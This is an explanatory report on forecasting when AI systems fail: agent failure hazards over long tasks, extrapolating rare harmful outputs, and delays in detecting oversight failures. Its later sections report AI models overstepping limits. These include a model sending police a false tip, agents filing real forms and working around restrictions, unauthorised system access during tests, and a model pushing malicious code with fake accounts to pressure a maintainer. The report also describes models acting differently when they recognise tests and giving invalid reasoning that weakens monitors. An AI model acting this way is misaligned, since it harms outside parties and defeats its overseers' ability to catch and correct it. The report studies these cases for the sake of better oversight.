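| 3 | Qwen3-8B | 24 or 48 | 9.5 points |
| 4 | gpt-oss-20b | 48 or 96 | 31.5 points |

The assumption failed in all four experiments. In the first, 87% of runs got the first 24 steps right when the task ended there, but only 72% did when it continued to step 48. In the second, the extra failures came mostly just before the point where the shorter task would have ended. The failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when these were the last steps and 13.4% when the task went on.

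Asking for twice as many steps also means giving the model lists twice as long. To separate the two changes, Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the long lists but asked for only 24 values. The longer lists alone lowered accuracy by 11.5 points, although they added only 144 tokens to the prompt. Asking for more steps had little effect on this model. On gpt-oss-20b, both changes clearly lowered accuracy, and the longer lists accounted for about half of the total drop.

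The experiments also measured the hazard within each run, which doesn't require the assumption about first steps. If the hazard is constant or falling, a run with a 70% chance of getting through 24 steps has at least a 49% chance of getting through 48. In the first experiment, the share of runs that got all 48 steps right was about 50 percentage points below the minimum this rule allows, so the hazard rose for at least some of the lists. But the methods that use only end-of-task results exaggerated the rise. In the second experiment, they gave a k of 5.2 at the more random setting, while the same method applied within runs gave 3.6.

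The model could still do the later steps. When Zhao gave it steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24, its error rate returned to the level of a short task. An operator could therefore split long jobs into parts, but would need some way to check each part's result before passing it to the next.

The hazard may rise because models copy their own mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models became less accurate on each turn after researchers inserted errors into the record of earlier turns. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reason before answering did not. Since both models in Zhao's experiments reason first, copied mistakes probably don't explain those results. The hazard may also rise because models lose count of their steps. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) finds that inserting blocks of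 text damaged a model's step count far more than its work on each step.

Zhao's experiments tested two fairly small models on list arithmetic, not agents using tools. Nobody has run the same test on METR's tasks, so it is uncertain whether the first hour of a long software project is harder for an agent than a one-hour job.

### Measuring the hazard at every step

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) recorded when each run failed instead of comparing tasks of different lengths. The test is based on the marshmallow experiment, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, an agent chose whether to keep waiting or take the smaller reward, which counted as failure. The study included 84,540 runs with eight models.

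Overall, 17.6% of the runs failed, including 6.2% that failed at the first step. Over the other 19 steps, the hazard averaged about 0.7% per step. The pooled hazard was therefore high at first and soon fell.

Individual models differed:

- GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low, nearly flat hazard.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed mostly in the first few steps.
- Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had one peak at the start and another in the last six steps.

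Some instructions also told the agent to act as a child, which multiplied its odds of failing at any given step by almost nine compared with acting as an adult. The pooled curve therefore mixes agents with different failure rates, as in Zhao's objection. Some of the fall in the failure rate after the first step must come from the agents most likely to fail dropping out, and the early spike shrank when Bogdanov and colleagues removed the personas.

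This is the most direct of the three measurements, but the kind of failure it measures is very artificial. The agents had no work they could get wrong and failed by stopping on their own, and most of the models were small or old. The results show that the hazard can differ in shape between models, so a curve measured on one agent may not apply to another.

### Errors long before the visible failure

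The timing of a failure depends on whether failure means the mistake that ruins a task or the moment when someone could notice it. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents, using a language model to draft the labels and two people to check them. The median failed run lasted 27 steps. In half of the runs, the decisive mistake came by step 7, the point of no return by about step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble by about step 16.

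In one run, the agent tried to enter a project's folder at step 2. The command failed silently, and the agent built an entire website in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared at step 23.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in teams of agents. In 88 failed runs from one collection, the fault typically entered 18% of the way through. A language model identified the step where each fault entered, and no human checked its labels, though in 59% of the runs they were within one step of an earlier human label.

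These figures don't prove that the hazard is highest early on. Both studies measured timing only in failed runs, but the hazard also depends on how many runs got past each step safely. The length of a failed run also includes the time the agent spent working after the mistake. In *Failure as a Process*, only 18% of failed runs ended soon after the point of no return.

An early mistake comes about nine steps before the visible failure, so it would be useful if it worked as a precursor. But an alarm at every mistake would also go off in the 71% of successful runs where the agent made at least one mistake and then corrected it.

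Zhao, Li and colleagues also tested a separate language model as a monitor, which read the start of each run and assessed whether the run could still succeed. Its alarms were correct 82% of the time, but its median lead time before the point of no return was zero, and it flagged only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures before that point. Although it mostly detected failures that were already inevitable, stopping those runs early could still save money.

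The monitor missed many failures because it wasn't given the task's requirements. Giving it the main ones raised the share of runs that would fail that it caught from 18% to 29%. Wang and colleagues found that in 72% of the failed runs, the agents had evidence against the mistaken belief before the failure became visible. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it.

### Predicting which runs will fail

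Some published systems appear to predict failures much better than this. They give a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful run 85% to 94% of the time. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues show that most of this success can come from recognising hard tasks. More than 99.9% of the pairs in such a test come from different tasks or different models. A predictor that used only how often each agent failed at each task, without any data from the current run, scored 94.5%. When they compared only runs of the same task by the same agent, it scored 50%, no better than guessing.

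In these fairer comparisons, predictors that did observe the current run scored only 50% to 55% early in the run. For agents based on Llama 3 models, the score rose from 52% after two turns to 65% after 20, but it stayed at chance for an agent based on the stronger Qwen3-Coder. In a simulation with a fixed budget, stopping runs early was worthwhile only when the score reached roughly 84% to 93%. Using task difficulty to decide which tasks to attempt worked better than stopping runs partway.

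### What an operator can forecast

An operator can measure a failure rate for a class of tasks. Suppose a company's agent has attempted 200 database migrations, each of which would take a person about two hours, and 30 failed. The failure rate is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 21%. If the company starts ten more such jobs tonight and they fail independently, the chance that at least one will fail is about 80%. This estimate is enough to decide how many backups to keep or how many people to put on call.

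The rate is less reliable for longer jobs. For eight-hour migrations, a constant hazard predicts 52% success, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 predicts 69%. The company would have to run some eight-hour jobs to find out which prediction is closer.

The operator can't forecast when a particular run will fail, even with a rise as steep as the one in Zhao's arithmetic task. For Qwen3-8B on 48-step tasks at the less random setting, one estimate of k within runs was 4.2. If failures on a task of known difficulty typically came at step 30, 95% of them would fall between steps 14 and 45. That range is about as wide as the typical number of steps before failure. For real work, the operator would also have to estimate the task's difficulty.

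Better data could at least show whether agents become more likely to fail as a task goes on. Zhao recommends that benchmarks record whether each run is still correct at checkpoints fixed in advance, and include short and long versions of some tasks that begin the same way. A benchmark that already repeats its runs could add this with little extra work. Developers of failure monitors could use the same records to compare successful and failed runs of the same task at each checkpoint. If a signal distinguished the two well before the point of no return, with few false alarms, an operator could forecast individual failures without knowing how the hazard changes over a run.

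## Rare harmful outputs in mass deployment

An agent's hazard may depend on how far it has progressed through a task. A chatbot that answers each query separately has no task progress, so the natural unit for its hazard is the query.

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in a million queries. A test of 1,000 queries has only a 0.1% chance of producing one. Even if every answer in the test is harmless, the true rate of harmful answers could be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025. At that volume, one harmful answer per million messages would mean about 2,500 a day.

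### Elicitation probabilities

A safety test often records one answer to each query and marks it as harmful or harmless. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This chance is often small but not zero, because language models choose their words partly at random. Two queries that a model refused in a test may have elicitation probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a billion, and only the first suggests that slightly different queries might produce the behaviour.

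Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show that checking one answer per request can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. They gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests, worded plainly and without tricks. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the likeliest next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

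### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Jones and colleagues use the most dangerous queries in a small test to forecast how dangerous the worst query will be in a much larger deployment. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

A probability of one in a million scores −2.6, 1% scores −1.5 and 50% scores 0.4. Every score corresponds to a probability below 100%, so extrapolating the scores can't give an impossible answer.

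Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as the worst flood in a century, implies that for many distributions the logarithm of this share follows nearly a straight line at the top end:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. To find the score Q(n) that one query in n exceeds, set S equal to 1/n. Then −ln n = aQ(n) + b, so

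Q(n) = −(ln n + b) / a.

Jones and colleagues print this formula with a minus sign before b, which appears to be a slip. Schwarzer and Niekum give the version above in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026).

Converting the score back into a probability gives

−ln p = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a).

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies −ln p by the same factor, which is below 1. For example, if the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability p of 0.000001 and the worst in 1,000 has 0.0001, −ln p has shrunk by a third. The forecast is then that it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase.

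| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% |

With the misprinted sign, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 99.6% instead of 1.7%.

The worst query accounts for only part of the risk. If a model answers n queries once each, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

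1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

If the line in the example continues indefinitely, the average elicitation probability is about 1.3 in a million. A deployment of 100,000 queries would then have a 12% chance of producing at least one harmful answer, although its worst query would produce one only about 1.7% of the time. More than 90% of this risk comes from the most dangerous 0.1% of queries, and a test of 1,000 queries contains only about one such query.

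### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 topics involving dangerous chemical or biological substances. For each topic, they had a model write up to 100,000 queries meant to draw out prohibited information. They then used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base versions.

The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true worst elicitation probability 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the test queries. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

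The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of them were off by less than a factor of ten, the rest must typically have been off by a factor of more than 1,000. Most of these large errors concerned tiny probabilities, and in absolute terms the average error was below two percentage points.

In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. They also ran a smaller experiment with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a deployment query succeeded more than half the time but no test query did, the method predicted this in 75% of cases.

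The researchers also tested the method on misaligned choices. They gave a model up to 100,000 role instructions, such as to act as a medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. But a model's answers to such questions may differ from what it would do in practice.

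### Cheaper estimates of rare answers

Sampling is a slow way to measure a small elicitation probability. If a query succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, 1,000 samples will probably contain no success at all. Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples by creating an unsafe version of the model. They alter its internal activity to weaken its tendency to refuse, sample answers from this version, and correct for the change:

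estimated p = average of [h × P(answer from original model) / P(answer from unsafe version)],

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. If the unsafe version gives a particular harmful answer 10% of the time and the original gives it 0.001% of the time, each occurrence counts as 0.0001 of a failure.

The method used 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling and produced matching estimates. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It requires access to the model's parameters, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on fairly small models answering single queries without a separate reasoning stage.

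More precise estimates could improve the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests that its method could help in this way. But more precise estimates would not reveal dangerous kinds of query that are missing from the test set.

### From queries to dates

Jones and colleagues forecast risk by number of queries, so a company needs to know its daily traffic to convert the forecast into dates. If the average elicitation probability is p and q queries arrive each day, the hazard is p × q failures per day and the average wait for the first failure is 1/(p × q) days. The table uses the example above, which averages 1.3 failures per million queries.

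| Queries per day | Average wait for the first failure | 95% chance of a failure within |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 75 days | 225 days |
| 100,000 | 7.5 days | 23 days |
| 1 million | 18 hours | 54 hours |
| 10 million | 2 hours | 5 hours |

These figures count only queries like those in the test. If the test consisted of attempts to obtain dangerous information, ordinary requests for recipes don't count towards the traffic.

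With steady traffic, the hazard is constant, because the next query is as likely to produce a failure as the first one was. The worst query so far gets worse as the deployment goes on, but only because users have tried more queries. Nothing builds up inside the model, although the trend may look like the growing stress on a fault.

Heavier traffic shortens the average wait between launch and the first failure, but it shortens the forecast window by the same factor, so the window is just as wide relative to the wait. But the company chooses when to launch. If it plans to launch in three months and expects a million such queries a day, it can say now, with 95% confidence, that the first failure will come within 54 hours of the launch. This forecasts the timing to within about two days, three months ahead, but doesn't identify the user who will receive the harmful answer.

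Heavy traffic also makes errors in the estimated failure rate matter less. When Jones and colleagues used 1,000 test queries to forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer, they were typically off by a factor of about 20. If the failure rate were 20 times lower than expected, a system with 10 million queries a day would still have a 95% chance of a failure within five days, while the average wait at 10,000 queries a day would increase from 75 days to four years.

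Relative to the wait since launch, a company can predict the timing of the hundredth failure more precisely than that of the first, because short and long gaps between failures partly cancel out. At a million queries a day, the hundredth failure would come after about 75 days, with a 95% window from day 61 to day 91. But this prediction depends on an accurate failure rate. If the rate is twice as high as expected, the hundredth failure would come around day 38.

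### When future queries differ from past ones

All these forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the two distributions differ.

Growth in traffic is the easiest change to account for. IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in early November 2026, 200 million more than two months earlier. At a constant 10,000 relevant queries a day, the expected number of failures in the example reaches one on day 75. If traffic grew at the same rate as ChatGPT's user base, 20% every two months, the expected number would reach one on about day 68.

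Changes in what people ask are harder to allow for. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that, six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many different tasks. A test set made from last year's conversations may contain few or none of the new tasks.

Schwarzer and Niekum show why a forecast can be badly wrong when the test misses a kind of query. The ten highest scores in a small test may all come from common kinds of query, while the worst query in deployment comes from a rare kind whose scores follow a different line. They tested the method on real user prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic, scoring each prompt by the probability that the model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models. In a separate experiment on attempts to extract a password, they took the test queries only from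 the mildest group and the deployment queries from other groups, and the squared forecast error more than quadrupled.

They propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They trained models so that the line fitted to a small test would also predict the worst queries in a larger set. In their two main settings, this reduced the squared error on new tasks by factors of 14 and about 60. Their language models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the training works only for kinds of query that developers can already sample.

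Users can also raise the risk by adapting their queries. Angell and colleagues generated 25 neutral rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. For one request, the most effective rewording raised the chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. Repeated attempts to reword a request are therefore much more dangerous than the same number of unrelated queries. If a user posts a successful wording online, others may copy it, so one failure can lead to many more, much as an earthquake triggers aftershocks.

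Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast during deployment, using the queries that arrive. This would help with gradual changes, but a new trick could still spread before the company had measured its effect.

### New models and old conversations

When a company replaces its model, the elicitation probability of every query can change on the same day. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often successive OpenAI models gave disallowed answers in ChatGPT. Automated graders checked conversations from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data.

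| Disallowed answers per 100,000 responses | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

The rate of hateful answers more than tripled with one release, halved with the next and then doubled. Estimates of the wait until the next hateful answer would have been wrong by the same factors if they had been calculated from the old model's rate.

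Williams and colleagues tried to forecast the new rates by taking conversations with the previous model, removing its last response and having the new model write a replacement. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. For GPT-5.4, the method was more accurate than assuming no change from the old rate in only 11 of 20 categories. However, it was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

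The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but GPT-5.4 produced 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real service. With a perfect simulation, their largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

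Failure rates also drifted while the same model was in use. In a typical category, they varied more within one model's deployment than between models, but OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this. The largest changes, though, came with new models.

The simulation still can't find very rare failures by brute force. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of containing such a failure.

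### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

An update can also cause a failure that is common from the first day. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

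OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the positive results from users. None of the evaluations it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.

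A larger test of the same kind would not have helped. The behaviour was common enough for users to notice within days, so a modest number of queries could have revealed it if OpenAI had been measuring it. Extrapolating elicitation probabilities has the same limitation, because someone must first choose which behaviour to look for. An audit that looks for unfamiliar behaviour could help. Williams and colleagues found that theirs would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release.

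By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The trigger was the release, whose date OpenAI had set. Anyone who knew that date could have said when a failure caused by the update would begin, but not whether one would occur. By contrast, a company can be almost certain that a rare failure will occur soon after launch when traffic is heavy.

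For updates, the hazard rate is therefore more useful measured per release than per day. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. If one of those five failed this badly, the estimated rate is 20% per release, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5% to 72%. This range is too wide to predict whether the next update will fail, but a company can still use its release calendar to plan when to have extra staff on duty and the previous version ready to restore.

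## Human oversight that fails before anyone notices

OpenAI could see within about three days that its GPT-4o update had gone wrong, because the change showed up in ordinary conversations with a huge number of users. A harmful action that a model takes only once, in an automated test whose output nobody reads, can go unnoticed for months. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic found out on 28 September, 72 days later.

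The people responsible for the model did not notice that it had acted wrongly, which was a failure of human oversight. Human oversight is the work people do, directly or through monitoring software, to spot and correct what AI systems do wrong.

### The false tip

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. One page had a police form for tips about a murder. The model submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the website described no suspect. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone.

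According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and had never reached investigators. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) dates Anthropic's call to 7 October and quotes the police describing the two-month delay as "unacceptable".

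Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers the tip and other unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Claude models had run commands on outside servers, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on one of their own tools. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents sent the State Department 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, after practice versions of the form failed to load. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact and attributed most of them to "persistence", in which a model that can't complete a task as given works around a restriction instead of stopping.

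Anthropic found most of these cases by going back through transcripts of what its models had done. Park (2026), in *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한*, describes how the search widened. In July, Anthropic began with cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet access. It then added tests that deliberately allowed internet access, and later also looked for milder incidents. By October it was also searching records of its staff's use of Claude.

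After finding the tip, Anthropic shut down the automated process that had sent it and added a validation step for future tests. It also turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It built software that blocked all the reported actions in tests, and it is changing how it trains its models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from 31 August, describes an earlier change, a program that intervenes immediately if a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access.

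### Only the discovery has a clear date

Seismometers record when an earthquake starts, but people often know only when they discovered an oversight failure, not when it began. In the Philadelphia case, the police know the submission occurred at 11:27 p.m., but oversight may have failed earlier, when someone wrote instructions that allowed the model to submit forms or started the test without arranging for anyone to check its output.

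The record of recent incidents is also always incomplete. Suppose a company's agents cause three incidents a month and each takes two months to come to light. Then

undetected incidents = incidents per month × average delay = 3 × 2 = 6.

This is a long-run average. If incidents happen at random, the number undetected at any moment will usually be between 2 and 11.

Now suppose one of two changes occurs at the start of month 3. Either better monitoring cuts the delay from two months to half a month, or the delay stays the same and the number of incidents doubles to six a month.

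| Month | Reports if detection speeds up | Undetected at end of month | Reports if incidents double | Undetected at end of month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 12 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.5 | 6 | 12 |

In month 3, the company with better monitoring reports more than twice as many incidents as the company whose problem has doubled. Even a lasting rise in reports can come from better detection. If a company has 6 incidents a month and begins to eventually find three-quarters of them instead of half, its reports rise permanently from 3 a month to 4.5.

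The cluster of reports in autumn 2026 is weak evidence that models had started to misbehave more often, because Anthropic had widened its search several times since July and lowered the severity threshold for counting a case. Political pressure may further increase the number of reports. Cross reports that a White House task force told AI companies to disclose unauthorised agent behaviour immediately and said this was "not optional".

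Some delays are much longer than two months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet connection. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some relevant transcripts, including those of the fourth case, which happened in January 2026. Anthropic found that case in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. If three incidents happened each month and the average delay were seven months, 21 would be undetected at any time.

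A company that calculates its average delay in discovering incidents from the known ones will underestimate it, because the incidents that take longest to discover are still missing. Epidemiologists have a similar problem with late reports of disease, and they correct for it by estimating what share of recent cases they already know about. If delays follow an exponential distribution with an average of two months, people discover 39% of incidents within one month, 63% within two and 86% within four. If two incidents from a month ago are known, the estimated total is then about five. This correction depends heavily on the estimated average delay. If the average were seven months, people would discover only 13% of incidents within a month, and the estimated total would be about 15.

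### Incidents per transcript or per run

Calculating a hazard rate also requires a count of the occasions when an incident could have happened. After finding the January case, Anthropic extended its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known cases again and no others as severe.

It is reassuring that the search caught all four known cases, but four are too few to show that it is thorough. A search with a 47% chance of catching each case would catch all four 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew about these cases beforehand, which may have made them easier to find than unknown ones.

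Four cases in 481 million transcripts is a rate of one in 120 million. Three in the first 141,000 is one in 47,000, about 2,600 times as high. Neither rate predicts much about a new project, because all four cases happened in tests that one outside partner had built and accidentally connected to the internet.

A rate is easier to estimate when someone has examined a fixed set of runs. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). No harm resulted.

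The rate of misbehaviour is 21% per run, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 36%, but it applies only to that model, that exercise and those settings. It does not measure how often oversight fails. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, during the evaluation. An organisation that did not watch its network traffic could have missed the same misbehaviour for much longer.

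### Work that no human reviews

Forecasting a breakdown of oversight the way Reid reasoned about the San Andreas Fault would require choosing a quantity to stand in for stress. An obvious candidate is the share of AI work that no human reviews.

This share must already be very high at the largest companies. Reading each of Anthropic's 481 million transcripts for one minute would occupy about 4,000 people for a year. Reading only the 9.2 million flagged transcripts would still occupy 77 people for a year. But companies do not appear to publish the share regularly, so forecasters have no trend across models to extrapolate.

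Suppose people review a randomly chosen share r of the transcripts and recognise every incident they see. On average, a new kind of failure will then have happened 1/r times by the time someone catches it. That is 10 times if people review 10% of the transcripts and 100 times if they review 1%. The unreviewed share rises only from 90% to 99% between these two cases, so it is a poor measure of stress when it is close to 100%. The number of failures per discovery, 1/r, shows the change much better.

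Companies can have AI systems review what people can't, but adding more reviewers helps little if each one relies on the others to catch mistakes. Suppose a single reviewer catches 80% of mistakes, but each of three reviewers working together catches only 40%. If their misses are independent, the three together catch 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%, slightly less than the single reviewer.

If one of the three reviewers were clearly responsible for the result and caught 80% again, the three together would catch 93%. A company could therefore improve its oversight without reviewing more work, so a share of unreviewed work that is tolerable at one company may be dangerous at another.

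### Detection delay as a warning sign

A growing delay between incidents and their discovery would be a more direct sign of weakening oversight. But a company can measure the delay only after it discovers an incident, which is too late for the delay to serve as a precursor. A seven-month delay, for example, shows how well oversight worked during those seven months but gives little information about the next incident.

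The measured delay between an incident and its discovery can also rise when oversight is improving. Suppose a company that usually finds incidents after one month searches its old records for the first time. It finds three incidents from last week and one from eight months ago. The average delay rises to over two months, even though the company is now catching new incidents faster and finding old ones it had missed.

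### Models that say they are being tested

Developers rely on tests to learn how a model will behave when nobody is watching. If a model recognises the tests and behaves better in them, its developers may relax their oversight too far.

Willison quotes Anthropic's safety documentation for Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that later sent the false tip. Anthropic did not report the full results of tests in which a model could commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime, because the model often said that it was being tested. The same had happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic also expected that Haiku 4.5 often recognised these tests without saying so, so counting only the times it did say so would understate the problem.

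Test results could depend heavily on how often a model treats an evaluation as a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the runs it treats as real use and 1% of the runs it treats as tests. If it treats 20% of evaluation runs as tests, evaluators will find misbehaviour in 8.2% of runs. If a later model has the same two rates but treats 90% of evaluation runs as tests, they will find it in 1.9%. The measured rate falls by more than three-quarters, but the later model is just as likely to misbehave in real use.

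Something like this may have happened when researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with other models. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation.

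Mythos 5 shows that a model can also behave worse when it suspects a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that, in simulated copies of the exercise, the model often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. A rise in testing awareness could therefore make some failures rarer in tests and others more common. An analyst who treated testing awareness as the equivalent of stress on a fault would not know whether a rise in it should raise or lower the measured failure rate.

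### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and people or programs can check it for signs of trouble. Oversight that depends on this reasoning becomes weaker as the reasoning becomes less reliable.

Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 gave invalid justifications for concluding that the people were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Both problems were especially prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies showed similar results. The researchers warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. A monitor that reads "these accounts belong to the exercise" has to check whether that is true, which takes far more work than searching for an openly harmful plan.

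Researchers could turn this into a measure of stress by counting how often a model gives a false reason for a risky action, and repeating the count for each new model. Järviniemi and colleagues compare models within one kind of exercise, which is a start, but a single comparison can't show how fast the stress is building, which seismologists call the loading rate.

Monitors could examine a model's internal activity instead of its written reasoning, as Nghiem and colleagues' monitor for emergent misalignment does. If such monitors improve, oversight could get stronger even as written reasoning becomes less trustworthy.

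No published study appears to show that any of these four quantities rises before oversight breaks down and stays low otherwise. Haiku 4.5 often said that it was being tested, and nine months later it sent a false tip. But Sonnet 4.5 also often said that it was being tested, and many models with high testing awareness may never have caused a similar incident. Anthropic's account of the tip does not suggest that testing awareness played a part.

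### Extrapolating to a date

There is still a reasonable case for extrapolation. AI agents' work can grow exponentially, as their abilities have, while the number of people available to check it grows slowly. Suppose a company's agents cause three incidents of a new kind each month and people review 10% of the transcripts. Suppose also that the work doubles every six months, incidents increase in proportion, and the number of reviewers stays the same.

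| Months from now | Share reviewed | Incidents per month | Average wait for first discovery | Average number of incidents by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 3 | 3.3 months | 10 |
| 6 | 5% | 6 | 3.3 months | 20 |
| 12 | 2.5% | 12 | 3.3 months | 40 |
| 24 | 0.6% | 48 | 3.3 months | 160 |

Each row treats that month's rates as fixed. The detection delay stays the same because reviewers read the same number of transcripts each month and incidents make up the same fraction of them. A company that tracked only this delay would see no change, even as the number of incidents before discovery doubled every six months.

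If the company considers oversight inadequate once a new kind of failure would typically happen 100 times before anyone caught it, oversight will become inadequate in about 20 months, or 17 to 23 months if the doubling time is between five and seven months. The company can predict this date because it chose the threshold itself. The estimate is precise enough to plan when to hire reviewers or buy better monitoring software.

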